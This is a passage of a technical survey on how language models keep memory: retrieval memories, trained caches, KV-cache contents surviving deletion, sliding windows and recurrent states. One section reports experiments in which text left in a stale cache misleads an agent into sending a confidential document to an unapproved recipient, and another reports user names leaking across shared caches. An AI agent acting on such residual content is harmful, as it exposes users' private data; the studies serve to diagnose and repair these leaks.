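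LongMem (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023, *Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory*) avoids staleness by freezing the model that writes the memory. LongMem saves the keys and values from the 18th of this model's 24 layers. A second network with half as many layers learns to read them, with the frozen model's hidden states as additional input. To speed up the search, LongMem averages the keys in each group of four neighbouring tokens and retrieves the 16 groups whose averages best match the query. The second network then attends to all 64 tokens in those groups. The memory holds about 65,000 tokens and drops the oldest when it is full.

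ChapterBreak tests whether a model can pick the true next chapter of a story from several candidates. LongMem was right in 40.5% of cases, compared with 28.7% for a Memorizing Transformer built on the same base model and 18.4% for the base model with no memory. When classifying short texts with 2,000 examples in memory and 20 more in the prompt, LongMem averaged 66.7% accuracy. The base model without memory scored 58.7%, and the Memorizing Transformer did no better. LongMem's advantage may come partly from its size, as it has 558 million weights and the other two models have 407 million. A larger memory did not always help, since 16,000 stored tokens gave better predictions than 65,000 for books of moderate length.

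Freezing the model keeps the cached keys and values from going stale, but only until the operator replaces the model. Neither experiment tested recall between sessions. Wu and colleagues cleared the memory at the start of every document, and they point out that memory that is easy to clear is an advantage when the contents are sensitive.

### Retrieval at a million tokens and beyond

Recent systems retrieve from much longer histories. *MSA* (2026) trains the retrieval step together with the rest of the model and reports that quality falls by less than 9% as the memory grows from 16,000 to 100 million tokens, with two data-centre GPUs holding compressed caches. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) builds several levels of summaries over the stored keys. It searches the summaries on the GPU, then fetches at most 4,096 exact tokens per key-value head and layer from main memory. Generating a token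 takes 8.4 milliseconds with a history of one million tokens and 10.7 milliseconds with two million.

Retrieval reduces how much of the cache the model reads, but not how much the operator stores. The million-token cache in *Recursive Sparse Attention* takes up 137 GiB. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens at each step but keeps its full cache, since any token might be relevant later. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving* finds that this kind of selection cuts cache reads by a factor of 6.6 to 32 at one million tokens. The work then shifts to the search, which still has to scan an index of the entire context.

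A model can retrieve the right tokens and still fail to use them. *PACE* tested Qwen3-8B on coding sessions of 100,000 tokens and examined cases where the cache held everything the model needed. Accuracy was 96% to 100% when the needed text was within 8,000 positions of the query, but 69% to 77% when RoPE placed it more than 16,000 positions away. *MSA* addresses this by numbering positions separately within each document, so that old documents don't get farther from the query as the collection grows. The earlier *Memorizing Transformers* more simply gave retrieved entries no position.

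### Training a small cache to replace a long text

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) treats keys and values as trainable weights. A Cartridge has the form of an ordinary KV cache for p tokens, where p is much smaller than the length of the text it replaces. Training starts from the real cache of the text's first p tokens and adjusts its keys and values by gradient descent while the model stays frozen.

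The obvious training task would be to predict the text itself. That produced a cache that had memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less space, but the model then answered other kinds of question poorly. The researchers therefore devised a procedure called Self-Study:

1. The program picks a chunk of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long.
2. It adds one of several general instructions, for example to ask a question about the chunk or to request a summary.
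3. The model writes a question or request, and then answers it with the chunk in view.
4. Training adjusts the cache Z so that the model predicts the same conversation x from the cache as it does from the chunk c.

The loss measures the difference between the two predictions at every token:

L(Z) = Σᵢ D_KL( p(· | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_Z(· | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probability distributions are the same. In tests on texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of ordinary reading with 38.6 times less memory on average. Llama-8B, which can read 128,000 tokens at once, could translate Kalamang, a language with few speakers, into English using a Cartridge made from a 484,000-token textbook on the language. Training a Cartridge took about 30 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs, which is reasonable for a company report that many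 people will ask about but expensive for a single chat.

*Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) offers a quicker way to make a small cache. The method selects keys and fits values so that attention gives nearly the same outputs as with the full cache. At 50-fold compression it was more accurate than Cartridges, but at 100-fold Cartridges did better on LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records.

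A user's memory would need to grow by one small cache per session, so it matters whether separately trained caches work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of Cartridges made from different companies' annual reports and found that the model could use both. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) tested caches of 20 patient records from LongHealth, each compressed 20-fold. Qwen3-8B answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right patient's cache loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, which was below the 37.5% it reached with no record.

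Training the caches together fixed most of this. In a quarter of the training examples, the program loaded other patients' caches as distractors, and the model learned to find the right one. Accuracy was then 79.0% with one cache loaded and 77.8% with all 20, compared with 87.4% when the model read the right record as text. An assistant that adds a session every day would probably have to keep training new caches alongside old ones.

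How far a text can be compressed without losing accuracy depends on its content. Accuracy on IBM support notes did not fall even at 100-fold compression, but on financial reports full of tables it fell from 66.8% with the original text to 62.7% at twofold compression and 23.0% at 100-fold. Even a compressed cache takes far more disk space than the text. At 20-fold compression, the cache for one patient record of about 12,000 tokens takes up about 86 MB. Position is also a limitation, because these caches occupy the first positions in the context. Loading one in the middle of a conversation forces the model to recompute the conversation so far.

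### Replaying a computed cache and a trained one

Anyone with the complete log, the weights and the position settings can recompute an ordinary cache, apart from rounding differences. The same is true of a retrieval memory once training has ended, provided the log records where each segment began. Recomputing a cache held under a session handle also requires a record of every deletion and edit, because the transcript may have changed since the model computed the cache.

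Replaying a Cartridge's training requires much more than the document. The model samples its training conversations at random, so replay needs either those conversations or the random seeds, together with the chunks, the starting cache and the settings of every training step. In *Cartridges at Scale*, a second, larger model writes the questions, and replay also needs that model's weights unless its questions were saved. Rounding differences can also build up over many gradient steps, so a second training run might well produce a cache that gives similar answers but contains different numbers.

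An ordinary cache can hold intermediate results that do not appear in the log, such as what a pronoun refers to. In a Cartridge, some of this extra content was first written out in words. During Self-Study, the model writes summaries of the document, answers questions about it and draws conclusions, and training then builds these into the cache. Any mistakes in them can enter the cache too. An operator who saves the conversations can therefore search them for claims that the cache may contain but the document does not. The conversations are an incomplete record, because training also uses the probabilities of words that the model considered but did not write.

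## What a key-value cache keeps after its text is removed

A model's KV cache can retain information about a passage after the passage is deleted from the conversation. The server may keep the passage's keys and values. Even if it deletes them, the keys and values of later tokens can carry information about the passage, because the model computed them while the passage was visible. The cache can then influence answers in ways that the remaining text does not explain.

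### What later tokens store

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, traced this effect in prompts for an agent that handles orders. Each prompt contains a rule that the agent may cancel only pending orders, along with the order's status and some further text. After the model had read the whole prompt, Li replaced only the cached keys and values of the status field with those of a different status. Changing the status from "pending" to "shipped" should make the agent refuse to cancel, but the model kept its old decision. On Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement recovered none of the change that rereading the edited prompt would have produced, while recomputing everything after the field recovered all of it.

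The later tokens might have held either a copy of the status or the decision. To find out which, Li kept the status the same and changed one token of the rule so that the opposite decision became correct. Li then copied the later tokens' keys and values from one version of the prompt into the other. The decision followed the copied keys and values almost exactly, whereas copying only the altered rule token's keys and values had practically no effect. The later tokens therefore held a conclusion that the prompt did not state.

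Most of this information was in a few places, often at punctuation marks and line breaks. In three models, the eight most influential later positions accounted for 74% to 79% of the decision, while eight random ones accounted for at most 3.5%. But the field's own entries matter more when the model only has to repeat a value from the prompt. The model also reads the field again if it writes out its reasoning before deciding. In that case, replacing the field alone was enough to correct Qwen3-8B's decision.

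### How far back a sliding window reaches

Some models save memory by letting each token attend only to the W most recent positions, including its own. This limit is called a sliding window. Information can still come from further back, because the positions inside the window may already have taken it in. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, work out the maximum distance. Within one layer, information can move forward by at most W − 1 positions, and each further layer can move it by the same distance again. If R_l is the greatest possible distance after l layers, then

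R_0 = 0

R_(l+1) = R_l + (W − 1)

and for a model with L layers

R_L = L(W − 1)

With 32 layers, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and a window of 512 tokens, the limit is 32 × 511 = 16,352 tokens. *LT2* (2026) proves the same result for models that apply one layer repeatedly.

The formula gives the maximum distance information could travel, but the useful distance is probably much shorter. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) reports that the effective reach grows much more slowly than the number of layers and favours recent tokens. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises a mathematical argument that the effective reach is proportional to W, regardless of the number of layers. Information is diluted as it passes from token to token. Each layer also adds its result to the vector already at a position, which gives recent content an advantage that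 grows exponentially with distance.

The limit also lets an auditor recompute such a cache by replaying only a recent stretch of the log, provided that every layer uses the window. Text from before the last 16,352 tokens can't affect the next prediction through the cache unless the model repeated some of it later.

### Recalling a code after its entry is gone

Research on shrinking caches often treats eviction, the removal of entries from a cache, as final. *SelKV* (2026), for example, describes it as permanently destroying the information in the discarded tokens. DeLise and Cromelin tested this claim by running five open models, without further training, with a rolling cache that kept only the latest 512 positions. The largest was Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that Meta released in August 2026.

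Each prompt introduced a secret code, continued with unrelated text and ended by asking for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They ran each prompt in three ways:

- With the rolling cache, the model read the prompt in order and kept the keys and values it had already computed.
- In the last-window control, the model read only the final 512 tokens and computed all its vectors afresh.
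- In the full-prompt control, the model had the whole prompt available.

The first two conditions both end with a cache of 512 positions. They differ in what the model could attend to when it computed the keys and values at those positions.

When the code was one token outside the final window, all five models answered every question correctly with the rolling cache, and the last-window control averaged 24.4%. This did not yet test memory of removed text, because the program removes the oldest entry only after processing a new token, so the code's entry was still available when the model answered. When the code was one position further back, its entry was gone and the models began to differ in accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the rolling cache.

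| Model | Code just evicted | Nine tokens after eviction, longer introduction | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32 | near 25 | near 25 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47 | near 25 | near 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 56 | near 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 89 | 39.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100 | 96 | 62.9 |

The first column overstates how well the models remember. The final question is only about ten tokens long, so the model had processed nearly all of it before the program removed the code. Those tokens could attend to the code directly, and the last token only had to get the answer from them. Even in the second column, the first word or two of the question may have had access to the code.

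The third experiment avoids this problem. An instruction near the start of the prompt defined the secret as the code that would follow a certain marker. The marker and code appeared after 32 to 1,024 tokens of unrelated text. In the cases that tested memory after eviction, the code was 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window, so its entry was evicted before the question began. The model had to carry the code forward before it saw the question, although the instruction had indicated that the code would matter.

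When fewer than 512 tokens separated the instruction from the marker, Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. In the hardest setting, at least 512 tokens separated them, so the instruction was no longer in the cache when the model processed the code. Glimmer then averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%. If a model either recovers the code or guesses at random, these scores mean that Glimmer recovered it in about half of the trials and Mistral in about a fifth. The code was at most 768 tokens (1.5 windows) from the end of the prompt, and the instruction was about 1,800 tokens (3.5 windows) from it, so the results don't contradict the argument that the useful reach is a small multiple of W.

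A correct choice among four codes does not show that the cache stored the earlier text in full, or that anyone could reconstruct it. The tests used artificial prompts with one marked fact, whereas ordinary dialogue has many facts and few signs of which will matter. The experiments also don't identify which vectors carried the code. As with MemoryLLM's pool, a wrong answer does not prove that the information was gone.

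The cause of the differences between models is unclear. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer both have sliding windows in their published designs, so training may have taught them to pass information forward, but they differ from the other models in many other ways. DeLise and Cromelin suggest training matched models with and without a rolling cache to test this. The weaker models may also have had trouble with the rolling cache itself. DeLise and Cromelin cite earlier work in which some models attended heavily to the first few tokens of a text and became unstable when those tokens were deleted.

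### A name in a document's cache

While developing KV-Repurpose, Ikeda and colleagues noticed that reusing a document's cache sometimes led the model to reproduce text that had come before the document. They tested this with 100 surnames, half common in the United States and half in Japan. A first request stated a user's name before a document. The system saved only the document's part of the cache, which excluded the keys and values for the name. A second request, which did not contain the name, loaded the saved part and asked the model a question about the document and for the user's name.

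The model produced 35 of the 100 surnames. When the first request left out the name, the model never produced it. The test made leakage easier to detect than in ordinary use, because a surname counted as leaked if it appeared in any of three attempts. The first request also told the model to recall the name, which probably encouraged it to store the name in later tokens. Still, a shared document cache could reveal one user's details to another, and searching the saved document's text would not find them. KV-Repurpose keeps user content out of its document caches because of this leak.

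### A rejected branch that stays in the cache

In these experiments, the program had removed the original keys and values. An application can also delete text from its transcript while the server keeps the whole cache, including the original entries. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studies this in agents that try a course of action and then reject it. The application drops the rejected branch from the conversation, but the branch may still be in the cache.

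In their main test, an agent must send a confidential document to an approved recipient. The rejected branch mentions a different recipient, who is not approved. The researchers built nine attack cases for each of seven open models, with three ways for the text to arrive and three degrees of emphasis. They ran each of the 63 cases in four ways:

- The stale version continued from the cache that included the rejected branch.
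- The fresh version rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript.
- The cold version restarted the model and processed the remaining transcript in one pass.
- The text version left the rejected branch in the prompt.

The researchers checked in every case that the stale and fresh versions received the same tokens at the decision step, and that the unapproved recipient's name was not among them. They also made the model always choose its most likely token, so chance could not change the result. Any difference between the two versions therefore came from the cache.

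The agent chose the unapproved recipient in 25 of the 63 cases with the stale cache, and in none with the rebuilt cache or a cold restart. In all 63 cases, the stale cache led to the same choice as leaving the rejected branch's text in the prompt. In matched control cases, where the rejected branch named the approved recipient, no model sent the document elsewhere.

Susceptibility varied widely by model. Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B changed their decision in all nine cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B never changed theirs. The first two models account for 18 of the 25 changes, and the researchers constructed all the cases, so the total does not estimate how often real agents go wrong.

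A stale cache is longer than a rebuilt one, which shifts the positions of later tokens. To check whether this shift was responsible, Zhang and Yang replaced only the tokens naming the unapproved recipient with the same number of neutral tokens. All 25 changes disappeared, although later tokens kept their shifted positions. In a further test on Phi-3.5-mini, with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which adds moderate randomness, the agent chose the wrong recipient in 178 of 180 runs with the stale cache and in none with the fresh one.

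Zhang and Yang separate the condition of the cache from its effect on decisions. Let L* be the transcript after the rollback, K′ the cache that the model actually uses, and κ(L*) the cache that it would compute from L* alone. The cache is consistent with the transcript if

K′ = κ(L*)

Let f(K, x) be the decision that the model makes with cache K and new input x. Decisions are consistent if

f(K′, x) = f(κ(L*), x) for every relevant x

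The first condition guarantees the second, but not the reverse, since the three models that never changed their decision also had stale caches. Those models might still behave differently with an input that the researchers did not try.

### Where the problem occurs, and how to repair it

Zhang and Yang say the failure does not affect vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving systems, because they look up saved caches by the text of each request. The risk is in caches held under a session handle. Zhang and Yang also produced the failure with the standard method for reusing a cache between turns in Hugging Face's transformers library, without altering the cache directly. It is not known whether commercial services that hide their caches are affected.

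An application can have this problem even if its rollback feature works as intended. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lets an application return to an earlier saved state. Zhang and Yang used this feature with five models to remove the rejected branch. They confirmed that the branch was gone from LangGraph's saved messages in all 45 cases, but the decision still changed in 25 of them. LangGraph restores the saved messages but does not control the server's KV cache.

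Telling the model to ignore rejected content was also unreliable. The instruction reduced changed decisions from 25 to 14 across the same five models, but GLM-4-9B still failed in all nine cases. Nothing in the cache marks the branch as rejected, so the model cannot reliably identify which content to ignore.

The application can repair the cache by recomputing it from the remaining transcript, cutting it back to its length before the branch, or loading a copy saved at that point. Each method prevented all the changes in the four susceptible models. Each also affects only one session, whereas clearing the whole server's cache makes the server recompute other users' conversations. Based on timings from one system, Zhang and Yang estimate that on a server with 64 sessions, local repair would add 101 milliseconds of processing and a full clearance would add 6,481.

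Truncating the cache is enough here because the rejected branch was the last text the model had read, so the cache held no later entries that depended on it.

### Erasing a passage from the middle

A passage may turn out to be wrong only after the model has processed thousands more tokens. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into a prefix p, the passage e to be removed, and a suffix s. The cache for p is still valid, but every entry for s may depend on e. Exact erasure therefore keeps the cache for p and recomputes the cache for all of s as if s directly followed p.

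The cost of this depends mainly on how much text came afterwards. Computing the cache for n new tokens after a prefix of length |p| takes

Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (|p| + i) = n|p| + n(n + 1)/2

comparisons between queries and keys in each attention head. Suppose a 100-token passage has 1,000 tokens before it and 30,000 after it. Recomputing the suffix takes about 480 million comparisons per head, while recomputing only the 100 positions of the passage takes about 105,000.

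KVEraser computes new vectors only for those 100 positions and leaves the suffix unchanged. A small add-on to the model produces the replacement keys and values from the prefix's cache and the erased passage. Training adjusts the add-on so that the model continues the text as if the passage had never been there. The replacement vectors therefore have to counteract whatever the suffix still contains about the passage.

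The main test gave Qwen3-8B two different numbers for the same key in a long text. The program erased the first, and the model had to report only the second. With KVEraser, the model was almost always right on texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, about as often as with full recomputation. From the shortest to the longest texts, KVEraser's running time rose by 29.6%, while full recomputation's rose 17.6-fold. Deleting the unwanted passage's cache entries and shifting the rest into place was unreliable, as were telling the model to ignore the passage and recomputing 15% of the suffix.

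Full recomputation, which erases text exactly, still did better than KVEraser on more realistic tasks. The question-answering tests used documents with misleading passages inserted, drawn from three datasets that KVEraser had not seen in training. KVEraser did better than the other approximate methods, but full recomputation was more accurate and took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long. When the task was to undo malicious instructions about which tool to use, full recomputation again did better and took 10.7 times as long. The experiments erased one continuous passage at a time, and the program was given its location in advance.

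Li and colleagues aim for correct behaviour and do not claim that the edited cache matches one computed without the passage. The old suffix stays in place, and the replacement vectors depend on the text they are meant to cancel. Good answers after such an edit therefore don't show that the information is gone from the cache.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* also describes changing a decision by appending a short correction to the prompt, which takes even less compute. The correction overrides the old conclusion without erasing anything, and it is visible in the log. This method worked well for changed order details.

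*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) measured the difference between masking a record and erasing it in models that keep their memory in recurrent states instead of a full KV cache. Even when an edit masked a record, an evaluator who already knew its possible value could often tell the edited memory from one that had never held the record, scoring 0.740 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's exact method, checkpoint replay, returns to a saved state and reprocesses the later text without the record. In all 80 test contexts, the resulting memory and next-token scores matched those of a run that had never stored the record. This works only if the operator still has the later text.

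### Edited transcripts and append-only logs

A cache may hold more than the log, depending on which log the auditor uses. An application usually works with an edited transcript, which contains only the text currently in the conversation. An append-only log keeps every entry, so when a user deletes a message, the program records the deletion and leaves the original text in place.

A stale cache can contain whole passages that are missing from an edited transcript, but an append-only log still has most of this content. The model had read the secret codes, the rejected recipients and the erased passages as ordinary text before the programs removed them. The surnames in the KV-Repurpose test were also on record, but in an earlier request. To trace such a leak, an auditor needs the logs of every request that contributed to a shared cache, possibly including those of other users.

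Replay also needs a record of what the software did with the text. For a rolling cache, the record includes the window size and when the program removed each entry. For a session that continues after a rollback, it includes whether the server rebuilt the cache or kept the old one. Replaying a cache edited by KVEraser also requires the add-on's weights and the location of the erased passage. With this information, an auditor could recompute both the cache the model used and the one the edited transcript would produce, and compare their effects.

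An append-only log still doesn't contain conclusions that the model never wrote down. In Li's order example, the log contains the rule and the status but not the decision, which the cache stores at a later line break.

Keeping deleted text also conflicts with a user's request to have it erased. If an operator removes an address from the log but leaves old caches in place, the caches may hold the last trace of it. Before removing the address, the operator should use the log to find every cache that the model computed after reading it, and delete or rebuild those caches, because it is much harder to tell which caches the address affected once it is gone from the log.

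## Recurrent states in state-space and linear-attention models

A KV cache has separate entries for every token, so a program can at least find the ones that belong to a deleted passage. In state-space and linear-attention models, each layer instead keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size array that it updates at every token. Everything the model can still use from the earlier text is mixed together in these arrays, with no separate entries for each token.

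### Writing to a state and reading from it

Control engineers use state-space models to describe systems whose next state depends on the present state and a new input. A state-space language model has many small systems of this kind in every layer, each with the update

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, hₜ is the state and yₜ is the output. Aₜ determines how much of the old state remains, Bₜ determines where the new input enters the state, and Cₜ determines which parts of the state reach the output. Early state-space models used the same A and B for every token. Mamba, a selective state-space model from 2023, computes them from the current token, so it can leave the state almost unchanged at an unimportant token and replace much of it at an important one.

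Take a state of two numbers that starts at (0, 0). The first input is 2, and B₁ = (1, 0.5), so

h₁ = (2, 1)

The second input is 1. A₂ keeps 90% of the first number and 50% of the second, and B₂ = (0, 1), so

h₂ = (0.9 × 2, 0.5 × 1 + 1) = (1.8, 1.5)

If C₂ = (1, 0), the output is 1.8, which is what remains of the first input. If C₂ = (0, 1), the output is 1.5, with one third from the first token and two thirds from the second, but the output alone doesn't show this split. If the model also kept 90% of the state at each of the next 50 tokens, only 0.5% of h₂ would remain. If it kept 99.9% at each token, 95% would remain.

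### Linear attention and the delta rule

Linear attention arrives at a similar update by simplifying the transformer. Ordinary attention applies an exponential to each score, so it needs every key separately. If the model uses the plain dot product instead, the sum over earlier tokens can be rearranged:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query. The model can add it up while reading and discard the individual keys and values:

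Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The output for a query is Mₜqₜ. Apart from the missing decay and scaling, this is the rule of Jeong's Hebbian adapter.

Adding works badly when a fact changes. Suppose the key (1, 0) stands for the time of a meeting, and the text first gives the time as 5 and later moves it to 8. Linear attention adds the two values and returns 13. The delta rule, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, trace to work by Widrow and Hoff in 1988, writes only the difference between the new value and the one the memory already returns:

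Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With βₜ = 1, the difference is 8 − 5 = 3, and the memory then returns 8. The old time is gone.

The rule can also damage unrelated facts. Suppose the 8 belongs to a different fact, with the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory matrix is (5, 0) before the update, so it returns 0.6 × 5 = 3 for the new key. This is 5 less than the correct value, so the matrix becomes (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). The new key now correctly returns 8, but the meeting's key also returns 8 instead of 5. Linear attention would have got both wrong, returning 11 for the new key and 9.8 for the meeting's. The delta rule stores the latest entry correctly but alters older ones with similar keys. Gated DeltaNet, a widely used version, also multiplies the old matrix by a decay factor at each step.

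### How large a full state is

Mamba-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, has 64 layers. Each layer has 5,120 channels, and each channel has a state of 16 numbers. The full state therefore contains

64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers

or about 10.5 MB at 16 bits each. Llama-2-7B stores 262,144 numbers per token in its KV cache, so the whole Mamba state is as large as that cache after 20 tokens. Mamba also keeps each channel's last four inputs for a short convolution. These add another 1.3 million numbers, and a program that saves a session needs them too.

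A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. If there are more possible histories than that, at least two of them must end in the same state, and the model will then treat them identically. The 5.2 million numbers of the Mamba state come to about 84 million bits. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so specifying one arbitrary token takes about 15.6 bits. Collisions are therefore certain once histories are longer than

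84 million / 15.6 ≈ 5.4 million tokens

At 30,000 tokens a day, a user's history would reach that length in about six months. The bound covers every possible string of tokens, most of which are gibberish. Ordinary text is more predictable, so a state could in principle distinguish typical histories several times as long.

In practice, recurrent models lose details much earlier. In *Memory Caching*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a UUID, a long random identifier, in a text and prompted models to return it, which is in effect a copying test. With 4,000 tokens of text, a transformer returned the identifier in 78.0% of cases and a recurrent model called deep linear attention in 18.2%. With 16,000 tokens, the figures were 40.8% and 4.0%. A UUID has only 128 bits, so a lack of storage did not cause these failures. The model has to select the identifier for storage, write it accurately and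 protect it from thousands of later updates.

### Titans: a small network as the memory

A matrix can only store linear associations. Titans replaces it with a small neural network M, which learns during use to return the value vₜ when given the key kₜ. At each token, the model measures the network's error,

ℓ = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

and changes the network's weights by gradient descent to reduce it. The rest of the model keeps its weights and supplies the keys, values and step sizes. The delta rule is the simplest case of this. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *δ-mem*, show that one gradient step on half of this error, with a matrix as the memory, gives exactly the delta rule.

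Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the "surprise" of a token, since it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. Surprise at the current token alone is a poor guide to importance, because a startling sentence may introduce several important ones that are less surprising. Titans therefore carries some surprise over from earlier tokens:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ

Mₜ = αₜMₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

In the second line, M stands for the network's weights. ηₜ controls how long surprise lasts and can fall to zero when the subject changes. θₜ is the step size, and αₜ makes old content fade. A program that saves the memory halfway through a text must save both Mₜ and Sₜ, because Sₜ affects the next updates.

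In one version of Titans, the network's output joins the current text as extra positions for attention. In others, it acts as a gate or forms a separate layer. Titans also has "persistent memory" tokens, but these are learned in training and stay the same for every input, so they store no information about a user. Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans handled texts of more than two million tokens and found hidden facts more accurately than the comparison models.

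Independent tests of Titans have been less favourable. Google published no code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built their own small version and trained it to fill in missing words in news articles. Its F1 score was 4.3% with the memory and 4.0% without it, while an ordinary transformer scored 4.2%. The memory also improved predictions of which film a user would watch next, but an established system did better. The researchers then froze the transformer and let only the memory network learn from new articles. After 50 passes through the data, scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly lowered them. They suggest that the frozen transformer's keys and values may no longer have suited the changing memory. They worked with chunks of 32 to 128 tokens, so their results are weak evidence of how Titans performs on texts of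 millions of tokens. Nie and colleagues left Titans out of their comparison of models trained from scratch because their attempt to reproduce it was unstable.

Neither the original work nor the reimplementation tested memory between sessions. According to *ATLAS* (2025), which develops a successor to Titans, learning typically doesn't carry over to a new, independent context once the memory is cleared. The paper therefore uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training".

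### Keeping old states as checkpoints

Memory Caching lets a recurrent model's memory grow. It divides the text into segments and saves a copy of the state at the end of each one. For a query qₜ, the model reads all the saved states Mᵢ and the current state Mₜ:

yₜ = γMₜ(qₜ) + Σᵢ γᵢMᵢ(qₜ)

Each weight γᵢ depends on how closely the current token matches the average content of segment i. When the memory is a matrix, the weights must vary from token to token, because with equal weights the program could add the matrices in advance and would be back to a single state of fixed size.

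Segment length trades accuracy against computation. The model is an ordinary recurrent network when the whole text is one segment, and it works much like attention, with a similar amount of computation, when each token is its own segment. A version that needs less computation reads only the few saved states that best match the current token.

The table shows the percentage of hidden items that each model retrieved from 16,000-token texts. The rows with saved states use the version that reads all the saved states.

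| Model | Passkey | Number | UUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 79.8 | 94.2 | 40.8 |
| Deep linear attention | 44.0 | 28.2 | 4.0 |
| Deep linear attention with saved states | 82.4 | 54.8 | 18.2 |
| Titans | 100 | 75.4 | 21.2 |
| Titans with saved states | 100 | 88.2 | 32.2 |

Titans did better than the transformer on the easiest test, so a fixed-size memory isn't always worse. Saved states raised every score that was below 100%, but the transformer still did better on the two harder tests at this length. At 4,000 tokens, Titans with saved states returned 89.4% of the UUIDs, and the transformer returned 78.0%.

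Behrouz and colleagues found that adding saved states slightly improved perplexity. When Nie and colleagues trained a Memory Caching model themselves, it had a perplexity of 29.84 on WikiText-103, far worse than a transformer's 20.90. However, Nie and colleagues developed a competing system, and the training conditions differed, so it is still unclear how well Memory Caching performs.

### Hybrids

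Many recent models use both a fixed state and a full cache. Kimi K3 and MiMo-V2.6, two open models released in 2026, alternate linear layers with attention layers. The linear layers process long text efficiently, and the attention layers can look up exact details. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, a hybrid had a perplexity of 19.56 on WikiText-103, against 26.03 for Gated DeltaNet alone and 20.90 for the transformer.

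*Memory Caching* offers an explanation for why hybrids work. An attention layer placed above a recurrent layer receives that layer's output at every position. In a simplified model, this amounts to saving the recurrent state after every token. The attention layer can then access earlier states that the recurrent layer has since overwritten.

Recurrent states are attractive for storing sessions because they are small and constant in size. A hybrid model loses this advantage because its attention layers still need a KV cache, which exceeded 32 GB at one million tokens in tests by Nie and colleagues. Saving a session requires saving both the cache and the recurrent states from the same point in the text.

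### δ-mem: an eight-by-eight state

Lei and colleagues instead add a tiny recurrent memory to an existing transformer, whose weights stay frozen. Each layer has an 8 × 8 matrix, updated by a gated delta rule. At each token, the layer queries the matrix and uses the result to adjust its attention query and output. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the memory contains 36 × 64 = 2,304 numbers, fewer than the 2,560 in a single token's hidden state.

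The paper compares three ways of updating the memory: after every token, once per message using the average of its hidden states, or after every token in several parallel matrices. The parallel matrices did best on LoCoMo, where they raised the score from 40.8% to 49.1%. On MemoryAgentBench, another set of memory tests, they raised the score from 29.5% to 38.9%.

Most of this improvement probably came from helping the model use text that was still in its context. When Lei and colleagues removed the history and left only the stored state, the model scored 8.05% on LoCoMo, versus 3.49% with neither. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 0.08% to 6.48%. The state therefore carries some information, but very little of what the model could read in the full text.

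Nie and colleagues got similar results. On five memory benchmarks, δ-mem averaged 29.28%, compared with 54.30% for a model of similar size that read the full history. With 32,000 tokens of history in memory, δ-mem averaged 65.93% on general reasoning tests, practically the same as the original model's 65.88%. Metis, which also uses linear states, fell to 43.35%.

### Saving, loading and merging states

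A saved recurrent state takes the same time to load regardless of the length of the text that produced it. *State Soup* (Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2024) used this property to build a library of skills for Mamba-2.8B. Each skill was a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite or translating English into French. The researchers saved the model's state after it read 32 examples of a task, and they stored ten states per task, each made from different examples.

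To find a suitable state for a new problem, the program compared states from the 32nd of the model's 64 layers. After the model had read two examples of a task, the most similar state in the library usually came from the same task. The program then averaged the new state with the retrieved one and used the result as the starting state for a test question. This raised accuracy, especially when the model had seen few new examples. Averaging eight states made from four examples each worked about as well as reading all the examples in one sequence.

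In one case, the researchers merged the state from a counting task with one from English–French translation. With suitable weights, the model continued the count in French and produced "quinze". They consider this example promising but don't treat it as evidence that skills can generally be combined this way.

Averaging ignores the order of the texts. For a single state-space layer, there is an exact way to join the state of one passage to that of the next:

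h(both) = h(second) + A(second) × h(first)

Here A(second) is the product of all the Aₜ in the second passage. In the earlier two-number example, reading the second token alone gives the state (0, 1). The first token's state decays to (1.8, 0.5), and adding the two gives (1.8, 1.5), the same state as reading both tokens in order.

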